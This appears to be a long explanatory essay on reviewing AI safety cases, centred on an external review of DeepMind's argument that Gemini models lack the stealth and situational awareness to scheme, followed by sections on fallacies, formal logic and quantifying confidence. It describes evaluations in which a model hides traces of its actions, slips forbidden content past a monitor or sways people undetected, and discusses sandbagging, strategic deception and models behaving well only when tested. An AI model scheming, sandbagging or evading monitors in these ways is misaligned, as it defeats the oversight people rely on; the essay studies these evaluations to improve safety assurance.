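Two reviewers applied the idea behind Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence to DeepMind's test results. They used verbal ratings because they thought any numbers would be too subjective. Their scale ran from strong, moderate and weak confirmation through neutral evidence to disconfirmation.

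| Ability | Claim | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate confirmation |
| Stealth | The model does worse on the tasks than humans | Moderate confirmation |
| Stealth | The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak confirmation |
| Situational awareness | A model that fails the tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak confirmation |
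| Situational awareness | The model fails the tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| Situational awareness | The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak confirmation |

The evidence therefore moderately supports narrow claims about how Gemini 2.5 Pro did on these tests, but only weakly supports the claims that matter in deployment.

The best evidence about stealth came from two tests. In one, the model has to cover up its actions by changing or deleting traces of them. In the other, it has to express forbidden content in a way that gets past a monitor. The customer support test was less informative, because a model could fail it through poor planning. Another test measures whether a model can influence people's decisions without being detected. DeepMind found that current models succeeded 35% to 56% of the time, but the reviewers thought the test measured persuasion more than stealth.

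The situational awareness tests had a different weakness. Nine of the eleven require the model to realise that it must change a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers concluded that there were only about three distinct tests. A score of two out of eleven could therefore mean that a model completed two variations of the same task, or that it showed two of the three abilities tested.

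The two reviewers who did this said that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the ratings themselves "were not directly useful". They recommended the exercise only if time permits.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers brainstormed alternative arguments and developed three of them into counter-cases. Each was meant to show that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that severe harm would happen.

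In the counter-case against the evaluations, the reviewers argued that the tests can't establish that the model lacks dangerous abilities. They gave six objections and thought any one of them could be enough to support this conclusion. Some concerned problems with particular tests. They also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging and had not explained why behavioural tests are a good enough kind of evidence for such a serious claim.

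The counter-case against human oversight adds practical details to the doubts about DeepMind's analogy. Human overseers get tired, ignore repeated alerts and come to trust systems that usually work. A model can also produce more output than anyone can read. If AI helps write the software that monitors AI, the oversight is no longer independent of what it is supposed to check.

The last counter-case concerns what tests of the finished model leave out. DeepMind gave no evidence about how it controls changes between versions, protects its testing software, handles pressure to weaken safeguards or ensures that its safety staff are competent. A problem in any of these areas could make good test results misleading.

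The counter-case against oversight is the most useful to DeepMind, since the company could answer much of it by describing a particular deployment and showing how well its reviewers catch planted faults. The counter-case about the organisation would apply to almost any safety case based only on capability tests. That may be a good reason for a regulator to ask for more, but readers learn little from it about DeepMind's argument. The outside reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left them out of the paper to save space, so readers can't examine those arguments step by step as the reviewers examined DeepMind's.

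### What the first reading had already found

An appendix to the review compares the doubts from the first reading with the results of the structured analysis. Many of the concerns the team later developed were already "immediately evident" when it combined everyone's notes. The members also saw at once that the safety case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering spotted more problems.

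The review doesn't print the full list of early doubts, so readers can't work out when every finding appeared. But the structured work clearly gave the team a list of defeaters tied to particular boxes, a model of the system and a check of the cited literature. It also revealed that nine tests were variations on one task and that almost nothing supported the label "threat modelling and examples".

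But the structured analysis also missed things. When the reviewers returned to their original notes at the end, they found four significant points that they had not developed:

- DeepMind considered whether the model *could* scheme, but not how likely it was to do so.
- It treated each ability as either present or absent, when a model might have it in part.
- A model might not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively.
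- DeepMind called the argument an inability argument, but its reliance on human oversight made it look like a control argument.

The point about partial ability seems particularly relevant to a model that solved two of the five stealth challenges. The confusion between inability and control is also close to the centre of the dispute, because how much stealth a model needs depends entirely on how good the oversight is.

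The whole team had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before its first reading, so this is not a clean comparison between reading with and without a method. The team also spent much of its time reconstructing things that DeepMind had not supplied, such as the system model and the criticality analysis. The reviewers said that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information before going further. Working without DeepMind's help therefore accounts for part of the four person-months.

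### A deployment standard for a research paper

The reviewers applied the standard they thought appropriate for a safety case that supports a deployment decision, although they weren't sure DeepMind had written one. If Phuong and colleagues mainly wanted to introduce some tests and sketch how a developer might use them, the lack of a hazard log or a numerical risk target is unsurprising. The reviewers described the gaps as typical of the field.

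Google cited the safety case in its published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in connection with its finding that the model had not reached an alert threshold. But the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its capability levels for misalignment exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and sets no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels.

By November the company was using the argument to interpret a worrying result. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind again described its approach as exploratory, but concluded that severe real-world harm was very unlikely because the model lacked enough stealth and situational awareness. The model had solved one of four stealth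 challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges. The company also reported checking for sandbagging and finding none, which partly answers one objection in the later review, though for a newer model.

That report makes the reviewers' demanding standard more reasonable, because DeepMind was using the same argument to help decide how seriously to take evidence of deception. The report doesn't prove that DeepMind relied on the argument when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

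The review has other limits as a test of Assurance 2.0. It covers one safety case, and no comparison group spent four person-months reviewing the same paper with another method. One of the method's creators took part, and the reviewers judged the value of their own work. They were also looking for reasons to reject the case, which is a poor way to judge how much its faults matter, even if it works well for finding them.

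The review includes no separate response from DeepMind. The closest thing to a reply is the company's clarification of the top-level claim. Ten days before the date on the review, the company published a new edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which no longer treats stealth and situational awareness as just an exploratory topic. Once a model has enough of both that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control, the company will periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk internal uses.

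A model that stays below this level and all the others counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. The framework requires a safety case only when a model reaches one of the higher "critical" levels. The company can therefore now accept a model partly because it scores low on stealth and situational awareness, without writing a safety case to explain why those scores are enough. Newer models may also be getting closer to the threshold. Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported gains on the misalignment tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave no details.

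## Does structure expose hidden assumptions?

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case noticed many of its problems before they applied a structured method, so it is hard to tell how much the method added. Supporters of structured arguments often say that structure exposes assumptions, but this could mean three different things:

- Structure makes a written assumption easier to locate.
- Structure prompts authors to write down assumptions they would otherwise leave out.
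- Structure reveals assumptions that nobody had noticed.

These claims need different evidence. A pharmacist may find side-claim W1, that the test questions resemble patients' questions, faster in a diagram than in a long report. Finding it faster doesn't show that the diagram led the team to write W1, or that it would help anyone find an assumption the team had missed.

### Fallacies in three real safety cases

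Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for bad reasoning in published safety cases. They found eight safety cases and chose three that a reader could follow without specialist knowledge. One supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically. Another was a preliminary study for treating all of Europe's airspace as a single system. The third concerned a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland.

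Two of the researchers separately read each case, noted faults, and then agreed on which were real fallacies. They judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe.

| Fallacy | Aircraft separation (GSN, 9 pages) | Waste store (prose, 22 pages) | Whole airspace (GSN, 2 pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Omitting key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
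| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Assuming the whole is like its parts | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 2 | 14 |

In a typical example from the aircraft separation case, the authors gave four reasons for claiming they had enough evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Only one was relevant. The other three stated that someone had specified parts of the training, which doesn't show that the training is good.

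The total of 45 is somewhat inflated, because 15 of the 16 "wrong reasons" are the same inference repeated. Counting it once leaves 31 separate faults.

The prose case had by far the fewest faults, and both reviewers found it the most compelling. This is weak evidence against GSN, since the three cases had different authors and subjects, and both airspace cases were preliminary. GSN may also have made faults easier to see. But the result shows that an argument drawn in GSN can still contain many steps that don't follow.

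The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. One found 24 of the 31 faults and the other found 12, with only five in common. The calculation used earlier to estimate missing defeaters gives a total of about 58 faults, which would mean the two reviewers together missed nearly half. This estimate is very rough, partly because people disagree about what counts as ambiguous. In the aircraft separation case, each reviewer marked two misleading uses of language, and they chose different ones.

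### The taxonomy of fallacies

Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of fallacies for safety engineers with no training in logic. They started from five general lists, the longest with 107 entries, and removed the fallacies they thought unlikely to appear in a safety case. The remaining 33 fall into eight groups. The examples below are invented for the medical assistant.

| Group | Example |
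|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The team defines an unsafe answer as one that its test would catch |
| Diversionary arguments | Forty pages about data security appear beneath a claim about doses |
| Fallacious appeals | Other companies use this test, so it must be good enough |
| Mathematical fallacies | The assistant made no mistakes in 20 questions, so its error rate is zero |
| Unsupported assertions | Nobody has reported another hazard, so there isn't one |
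| Anecdotal arguments | The assistant worked well in one hospital, so it will work in all of them |
| Omission of key evidence | Each part of the service is safe, so the whole service is safe |
| Linguistic fallacies | "Dose" means one tablet in the test report and a day's tablets in the claim |

A reviewer can decide which fallacies to check for based on the kind of argument she is reading. For example, she can check a statistical argument against the mathematical fallacies without first suspecting a particular error.

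The taxonomy leaves out deliberate deception, which seems optimistic given what Haddon-Cave later found about the Nimrod. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and engineers to test whether the taxonomy helps reviewers, but their paper reports no results.

### What formal logic can check

Some researchers want to go further than diagrams and write safety arguments in formal logic, so that software can check them. *Formal Assurance Arguments* (Graydon, 2015) surveyed twenty papers that propose this. Six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion. None of the twenty offered substantial evidence of a benefit.

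A proof checker can find a missing premise. It would reject the two-box argument about drug doses, for example, until the author added a premise linking the test questions to patients' questions. A checker can also detect premises that contradict each other. If the author states in one branch that no child can use the service and in another that some children use it, the checker will report the conflict, as long as both statements use the same symbols.

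But the checker accepts any premise that completes the deduction, even a false one. In one of Graydon's examples, an author could assert that a program will meet its deadlines if engineers have reviewed the code and it has passed its tests. The deduction is valid, but the premise is false, and only someone who knows about software timing would notice.

A checker also cannot detect when a word changes meaning. Graydon illustrates this with a fictional company called Desert Bank. Given that banks are next to rivers and that Desert Bank is a bank, a program will "prove" that Desert Bank is next to a river. In an AI safety case, "the model" could cause the same problem if it means a bare language model in the test report and an agent with email access in the top-level claim.

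Graydon examined the seven kinds of fault that Greenwell and colleagues had found. None was strictly formal, meaning detectable from the argument's form alone, and he doubted that formal logic would have helped people avoid them. He also found no evidence about how often human reviewers miss the errors that a checker can catch.

Formal logic may also be unreadable to managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors, who may be the people who know that a premise is false. Rushby, who favours formal checking, suggested that reviewers could use the software to remove an assumption temporarily and see which parts of the proof fail. This would help them trace what depends on an assumption once somebody has written it down. Graydon credits Rushby with being the only one in the survey to acknowledge that the benefits of formal arguments are still a hypothesis.

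### How a tidy decomposition hides an omission

Most safety cases include a step like this one, which Graydon uses as an example:

1. The team searched for hazards adequately.
2. Every hazard it identified is under control.
3. Therefore every hazard is under control.

An accident caused by a hazard nobody had identified would refute the conclusion. An author can make the argument deductive by changing the first line to "the team identified every hazard", but Graydon points out that this only moves the uncertainty into the premise.

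A diagram can make the problem harder to see. Suppose the team behind the medical assistant draws this:

```
GOAL       The assistant is acceptably safe for patients.
  |
STRATEGY   Argue that each hazard is under control.
  |
  +-- GOAL   Wrong doses are under control.              (tests)
  |
  +-- GOAL   Missed allergies are under control.         (tests)
  |
  +-- GOAL   Dangerous drug combinations are under
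             control.                                    (tests)
```

Every branch ends in evidence, and all three lower goals could be true. But a man with chest pain might ask how much antacid to take, get the correct dose, and not call an ambulance. The diagram has no box for this danger, and GSN's diamond for undeveloped branches can't mark the gap because the author doesn't know it is there. A reviewer who works down the diagram will examine three sets of tests and may never ask what else could happen to a patient. Someone who had only been told what the assistant does might think of this danger quite quickly.

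Parts that are safe individually can also cause harm together. The whole airspace case covered safety within each region but not what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in another.

The team could add an assumption that the list of hazards is complete. A reviewer would then know what to doubt, but not which hazard is missing. To judge the assumption, she needs to know how the team searched for hazards. Graydon compares this to a woman who says there is no car in her garage because she looked and didn't see one. Her argument is good because she could see the whole garage, but nobody can see all the hazards of a general-purpose model.

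In the Swiss waste case, a panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to study. Greenwell and colleagues suggested that the authors list some of the scenarios the panel rejected and explain why, so that readers could dispute the choice. A certificate that the team followed an approved search procedure is less useful. Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez point out in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* that an argument that developers followed the required process can't ensure that the evidence is sufficient for the claim.

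### Research on whether safety cases work

NASA sponsored two broader reports on assurance cases by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill. The first (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in various fields and reviewed methods for evaluating them. The second, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), examined seven claims about their benefits, using published case studies and interviews with experts.

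*When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (Winstead, 2025) summarises mostly favourable verdicts on assurance cases. The claim that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone was found easy to substantiate. The claim that they organise information better was also accepted, with the caveat that the rigour often required makes them less accessible. The verdict on whether they are an efficient route to certification was "maybe", once an organisation has experience with them.

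None of the seven claims is about whether reviewers find more faults, and expert opinion wouldn't be good evidence for such a claim. An engineer who has used safety cases for twenty years can say whether they help her organise her work, but she can't count the assumptions that she and everyone else overlooked. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) has the same problem because it is based on interviews with nine practitioners.

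Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research in about 2020 in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* and called the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". They research safety cases at York, where GSN originated, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. They named obstacles including a shortage of controlled studies, public safety cases and funding. They also suggested that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their systems better. If so, much of the benefit would come from building the argument, and a reviewer who receives a finished diagram would miss it.

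### Weighing the three claims

Structure very plausibly makes a written assumption easier to find, at least for readers who know the notation, because they have fewer places to look. The evidence for this is mostly common sense and expert opinion. Graydon proposed testing how quickly and how well people understand a formal argument compared with an informal one, and researchers could compare diagrams with prose in the same way. Readers who find an assumption may still not question it.

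The evidence that structure prompts authors to state their assumptions is mixed. One group in Graydon's survey reported that constructing a formal argument shows engineers which properties of a system are critical to its security, but some of its industrial partners saw no use in the formal part and wanted to skip it. CAE has a place for side-claims, yet DeepMind drew its argument in CAE without any. Authors seem unlikely to fill in such a place unless a reviewer or software requires it.

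The claim that structure reveals assumptions nobody had noticed has the least support. Gohar and colleagues say their defeater cards expose hidden assumptions, but they base this on two case studies of their own. A more interesting example is the missing handovers between air traffic regions, a fault that both of Greenwell's reviewers caught in both arguments that had it, although they agreed on little else. A diagram that divides the sky into regions may well make people wonder about the boundaries, but the people who wrote the arguments had the same diagram and missed the problem. The reviewers also knew the fallacy of composition by name, so they may have found the fault by asking a standard question rather than because of the diagram.

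### An experiment that could decide

Habli and colleagues note that companies are unlikely to pay for assuring the same system twice in order to compare methods. It would be much cheaper to have many people review the same document. Researchers could write a realistic cyber inability case of about twenty pages, plant twelve flaws in it, and leave enough information in the appendices for a careful reader to discover each one. There would be four flaws of each kind:

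| Kind of flaw | Example | Clue in the appendices |
|---|---|---|
| False written assumption | The case states that testers used the release version | The test log names an earlier version |
| Unwritten assumption | The argument works only if the model never saw the exercises in training | The list of training data includes a website with the solutions |
| Missing hazard | The list of attacks leaves out tricking staff into revealing passwords | The deployment plan gives the model access to staff email |

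The researchers would assign reviewers at random to four groups, all of which would get the prose. The first group would get nothing else, the second would also get a finished CAE diagram, the third would draw their own diagram, and the fourth would get a list of standard questions, such as whether the parts could interact. Everyone would have one day, including any time spent drawing, so that the comparison accounts for how long each method takes. All the reviewers would need training in whatever they were using. Whoever drew the finished diagram must not know where the flaws are, and the people scoring the reviews must not know which group each came from.

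Suppose reviewers with prose alone find five of the twelve flaws on average, and a gain of two would be worth having. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level requires about this many people in each group:

```
2 x (1.96 + 0.84)^2 x (2.5 / 2)^2  =  24.5
```

Four groups of 25 would take 100 working days, compared with nearly 80 for the DeepMind review. The researchers would need more people, or more flaws, to get reliable results for each kind of flaw. They should also repeat the experiment with a different safety case, since one document might happen to suit diagrams. Scoring should include false alarms and whether each reviewer would approve the release, because a reviewer could find eight flaws and still wrongly think none of them matters.

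This experiment can't test whether structure prompts authors to state their assumptions, because it uses safety cases that are already written. To test that, researchers could give several teams the same folder of test results and ask half to write a safety case in prose and half in CAE. The researchers would prepare a list of assumptions in advance and count how many of them each team writes down.

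If the reviewers who drew their own diagrams did best, regulators should ask reviewers to reconstruct the argument themselves instead of relying on the developer's diagram. The finished diagram might also help people catch written assumptions that are false but make them less likely to notice missing hazards. In that case, reviewers should list the hazards themselves before they see the diagram.

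## Can confidence in an argument be measured?

Two reviewers can find the same faults in a safety case and still disagree about how far to trust its conclusion. If one calls the case "fairly strong" and the other "broadly convincing", the person deciding whether to release the system can't tell whether they disagree. Some safety engineers therefore want reviewers to give a number, such as 95%. The number is useful only if everyone knows what it is a probability of.

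### Probability of harm and confidence in the claim

A safety claim can itself include a probability. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, the developer claims that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event is below one in ten million. Confidence is how strongly someone believes, given the argument and evidence, that this claim is true. Barrett and colleagues give the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts sun. If her forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, she can use that record to say she is 95% confident in this one.

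Both numbers affect the real risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that averages the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong, weighted by confidence. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in the claim above, and thinks the yearly risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong:

```
0.95 x 1/10,000,000  +  0.05 x 1/1,000  =  1/20,000 (approximately)
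```

The overall risk is about 500 times the limit in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The reviewer would have to be 99.99% confident in the argument to bring that risk down to two in ten million.

A developer can also raise its confidence by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the chance of losses above some amount is no more than a stated percentage. The weaker claim is easier to support, so a reviewer who compares the confidence percentages in two safety cases also needs to compare the claims.

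Modest confidence in a strong claim can be valuable. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) considers engineers who are 90% confident that an aircraft's software has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. There is then at least a 90% chance that the software never causes one, however many flights the aircraft makes. The remaining 10% doubt applies to the whole fleet at once, because every aircraft of that type runs the same software. Similarly, if an inability claim about an AI model is wrong, it is wrong about every copy of the model.

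### Three answers from the same numbers

An invented example, with the same shape as DeepMind's scheming argument, illustrates how much a calculation depends on assumptions about dependence. A reviewer gives a confidence to each premise:

- Theory: the model can cause severe harm only if it has both stealth and situational awareness (0.9).
- Claim A: it lacks the necessary stealth (0.8).
- Claim B: it lacks the necessary situational awareness (0.7).

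The argument works if the theory is true and at least one of claims A and B is true. Suppose the premises are independent, so that learning that one is false wouldn't change the reviewer's confidence in the others:

```
A and B are both false            0.2 x 0.3   =  0.06
at least one of them is true      1 - 0.06    =  0.94
the theory is true as well        0.9 x 0.94  =  0.846
```

But claims A and B might both be false for the same reason. A model that was sandbagging, for example, could have hidden both abilities. At worst, B is false whenever A is false. The chance that both are false is then 0.2, the same as the chance that A is false, and support falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The reviewer would get the same result without claim B, so the work on situational awareness would not have increased support.

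Both calculations still assume that the theory is independent of the inability claims. Without that assumption, the worst case is that, out of 100 equally likely possibilities, A and B are both false in 20 and the theory is false in 10 others. The argument works in the remaining 70, so support is at least 0.70 however the premises depend on one another. Support is at most 0.90, because the argument can't work when the theory is false. Mathematicians call these limits Fréchet bounds.

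Assuming independence roughly halves the doubt, from 0.30 to 0.154, so the side-claim that the two sets of tests fail independently needs its own evidence. The reviewer can also see where more work would help. Raising confidence in claim B from 0.7 to 0.8 would raise the independent result to 0.864, while raising confidence in the theory from 0.9 to 0.95 would raise it to 0.893. Even perfect tests of both abilities couldn't raise the result above 0.9 while confidence in the theory stays at 0.9.

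DeepMind's reviewers suspected that one of the abilities alone might be enough for severe harm. If so, the developer would have to show that the model lacks both, and the same three numbers, if independent, would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. This change in the argument's logic lowers the original result further than any assumption about dependence could.

Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar comparison for a parent claim with three subclaims, at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

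| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|
| It needs all three, with no assumption about dependence | At least 0.55 |
| It needs all three, and they are independent | 0.612 |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the problem | 0.85 |
| All three address the same doubts, so the strongest does all the work | 0.9 |
| Each independently removes doubts about the whole claim | 0.997 |

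A developer could pick a row because it gives a high number, so the reviewer should ask why that row fits the argument. The averaging row needs particular care. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that each of ten hazards is under control. The average is 90%, but if the hazards are independent, the chance that all ten are under control is only about 35%. The average is closer to the chance that whichever hazard turns up is under control.

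### Weighing a single piece of evidence

The numbers at the bottom of an argument have to come from evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby separate two questions about it. One is how probable the claim is after someone has seen the evidence. The other is how much the evidence contributed, which philosophers express with *confirmation measures*. The formula that scored the drug-dose tests earlier is one of these. A simpler one is the *likelihood ratio*, which is above 1 when the evidence supports the claim:

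```
P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

odds after  =  odds before  x  likelihood ratio
```

The statistician I. J. Good used the logarithm of this ratio, an idea he and Alan Turing had developed while breaking codes in the Second World War. The logarithms for independent pieces of evidence can be added together.

For the drug-dose tests, the ratio is about 1.06 (0.95/0.90) with textbook questions and 4.75 (0.95/0.20) with patients' own questions. A reviewer who was 90% confident in the assistant before testing would be 90.5% confident after the textbook test and 97.7% confident after the test with patients' questions. If the company reported only "90.5% confident after testing", nobody could tell that the test had added half a percentage point.

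Evidence that looks favourable can count against a claim. Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 tests. A well-meaning model that occasionally slips might manage this 30% of the time, and a scheming model that recognises tests might manage it 95% of the time. On these invented figures, the perfect record favours scheming by about three to one. A reviewer who had good reason to think scheming unlikely before the tests might still think it unlikely afterwards.

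More evidence of the same kind, such as a second textbook test, usually adds little. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that, given what reviewers already have, would be surprising if the claim were false.

People asked for a probability may also answer a different question. In a standard experiment, participants are told that a disease affects 1% of people, and that a test catches every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, but participants' average answer is 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people are instead reporting, correctly, that the test supports the diagnosis. An expert reviewing an AI safety case could make the same mistake, so it is safer to ask separately how likely the claim was before the test and how strongly the result supports it. Even rough verbal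 answers can help, though the reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* valued the exercise of giving ratings more than the ratings themselves.

### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer methods

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows showing which statements affect others. The author supplies probabilities for each statement, given the statements that point to it. Software then calculates how learning whether one statement is true changes the probabilities of the others. Unlike simply multiplying probabilities, a network can represent a shared cause of failure.

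Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from software testing. Engineers derive both a program and the "oracle" that testers check its output against from the same specification. A bad specification can therefore make both wrong, and a faulty program may pass. The medical assistant would have the same problem if the questions and the graders' answers came from one textbook. In Bloomfield and Rushby's network, a faulty program passes 33% of the time, or 13% if the engineers first insist on a specification that is easy to test.

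Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their input probabilities were "plucked from the air". The published inputs also don't match the result. With those inputs, a faulty program passes 5% of the time with a good oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one, and no mixture of the two can produce 33%. The point about specifications still holds, but a manager who saw only the final percentage couldn't have noticed the discrepancy.

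*Dempster-Shafer theory* lets an expert leave some belief uncommitted. She might put 0.6 on "safe", 0.1 on "unsafe" and 0.3 on "can't tell". Her belief in safety is then 0.6, and the plausibility of safety is 0.9, which is 1 minus her belief that the system is unsafe. This is more informative than an ordinary probability of 0.6, which would imply a 0.4 chance that the system is unsafe.

Dempster's rule combines the opinions of several experts by multiplying their figures for each pair of answers, discarding contradictory pairs, and rescaling the rest. If a second expert gives the same figures as the first, belief in safety rises to about 0.82. This increase is reasonable if the two experts have separate evidence, but not if they read the same test report. Researchers have since proposed many other combination rules, which suggests to Bloomfield and Rushby that nobody has settled how to apply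 the theory.

Companies have used some of these methods. BlackBerry QNX combined GSN with Bayesian networks in the six safety cases that auditors accepted between 2010 and 2016, but their acceptance doesn't show that the probabilities were right.

### Graydon and Holloway's counter-examples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods, most of which used Bayesian networks or relatives of Dempster-Shafer theory. The inventors had usually supported each method with one example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed the details of such examples and got implausible answers. They concluded that these techniques needed further validation before anyone relied on them in deciding whether to field a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of the counter-examples:

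| Change to the example | Effect on the calculated confidence |
|---|---|
| One of twenty subclaims has almost no support | It stays high because the other nineteen are strong |
| A claim at 95%, next to one at 50%, becomes ten smaller claims at 95% | The average rises from 72.5% to 90.9% |
| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete drops from 99.9% to 0.01% | It falls only from 90.0% to 86.4% |

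Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results. A reviewer who follows it checks the logic first and would reject a case with a hopeless subclaim or a worthless hazard list before calculating anything. They also multiply by confidence in the hazard list, so confidence of 0.01% would reduce the result almost to zero. If a claim were split into ten, they think each part would deserve less confidence than the whole because it would have less evidence.

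The reply is convincing for hopeless claims but less so for mediocre ones. A subclaim at 60% might pass a lenient check of the logic, and averaging it with nineteen others at 95% still gives 93%. A reviewer should therefore look at the weakest claim as well as the total. The answer about splitting claims depends on experts lowering their figures when the claims get smaller, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer no evidence that experts do this.

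### An attempt at numbers for frontier AI

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of the cyber inability template. They expanded the branch about novel attacks, which Feakins and colleagues later criticised. They claimed that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a novel attack and take the model offline. Detection would take up to one day, revising the safety case up to five, and shutting the model down up to one more, with no delays between steps.

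Barrett and colleagues assumed confidences between 0.6 and 0.9 for the evidence behind these steps, and made similar assumptions about the side-claims. Multiplying these confidences together gave an overall confidence of about 0.2. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. To reach 95% for this fragment, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. The fragment is a small piece of a full safety case.

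Part of the problem is that multiplication penalises thorough developers, because each assumption they write down lowers the total even though the case already depended on it. Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed both methods that Barrett and colleagues used, but no longer recommend either for general use. They still think multiplication is right for this fragment, because each step depends on the success of the one before. The low result therefore follows from the assumed figures, and a developer could raise it only by finding better evidence or a better shutdown procedure.

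Barrett and colleagues also looked for a better way to get the original figures. In the *Delphi method*, experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own until they roughly agree. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each told to play a role such as economist or policy analyst. The copies had up to five rounds to agree, and the final average was weighted toward the copies whose answers changed least.

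Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events that happened after the model's training data ended and whose answers were already known. The panel was better *calibrated* than the human forecasters on these questions, meaning that its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. They then asked the panel about eight doubts from the cyber template. It gave a 73% probability that attackers' own data would undermine the tests, and a 19% probability that a model would scheme to get around further training. Over ten runs, the answers typically varied by four to seven percentage points.

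That consistency makes the estimates reproducible, but not necessarily accurate. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and can all make the same mistake, even if they are given different job titles. Giving more weight to answers that change least also favors copies that ignore good arguments. The Metaculus questions are some evidence of general forecasting ability, but they don't show that the panel can judge whether a company would shut down a profitable model.

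Barrett and colleagues suggest combining human experts with language models, though they don't claim to have solved the problem. They also call for standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI, because they knew of none. They advise presenting confidence to executives in pictures rather than text where possible. Although credible numbers are very hard to get, they recommend doing the assessment because the work improves the safety case.

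### The argument about using numbers

Most practitioners seem unconvinced that confidence in an argument can be measured. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 of them had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number.

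A number also doesn't show how it was obtained. An expert might say 0.8 after a hundred trials or as a guess, and the two look the same once multiplied into a total. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious doubts about how its seals would behave in the cold. But words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure.

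People who favour numbers can reply that a decision to release implies a level of confidence anyway. Suppose delaying the medical assistant would cost a company $1 million, and releasing it would cost $50 million if the safety claim were false. On financial grounds alone, releasing makes sense only if the company is at least 98% confident in the claim. A reviewer can ask whether anyone would defend that figure. But the calculation shows only how confident the company needs to be, not whether it is that confident. It also requires putting a cost on the harm, and people are unlikely to agree on the cost of a catastrophe.

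Bloomfield and Rushby propose a compromise in which reviewers first look for defeaters and check that the argument is sound, and only then estimate how strong it is. They can use the numbers to compare two versions of an argument, find its weak parts, or decide how much evidence a less dangerous system needs. This order is sensible because, as the scheming example showed, changing "or" to "and" in the logic can matter more than any assumption about dependence. Someone still has to judge when evidence is strong enough to count a claim as established. The method would also rule out a number for many current AI safety cases. DeepMind's case, for example, still had open defeaters, so a reviewer would have stopped before calculating anything.

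### A record of past judgements

A weather forecaster can say "95%" because she knows how often she has been wrong. Reviewers of AI safety cases would need a similar record. Before the outcome is known, each entry would have to state the exact claim, the confidence in it, who gave that confidence, what evidence they had seen, and what result, by what date, would prove the claim wrong. Someone would then have to check and record the outcome.

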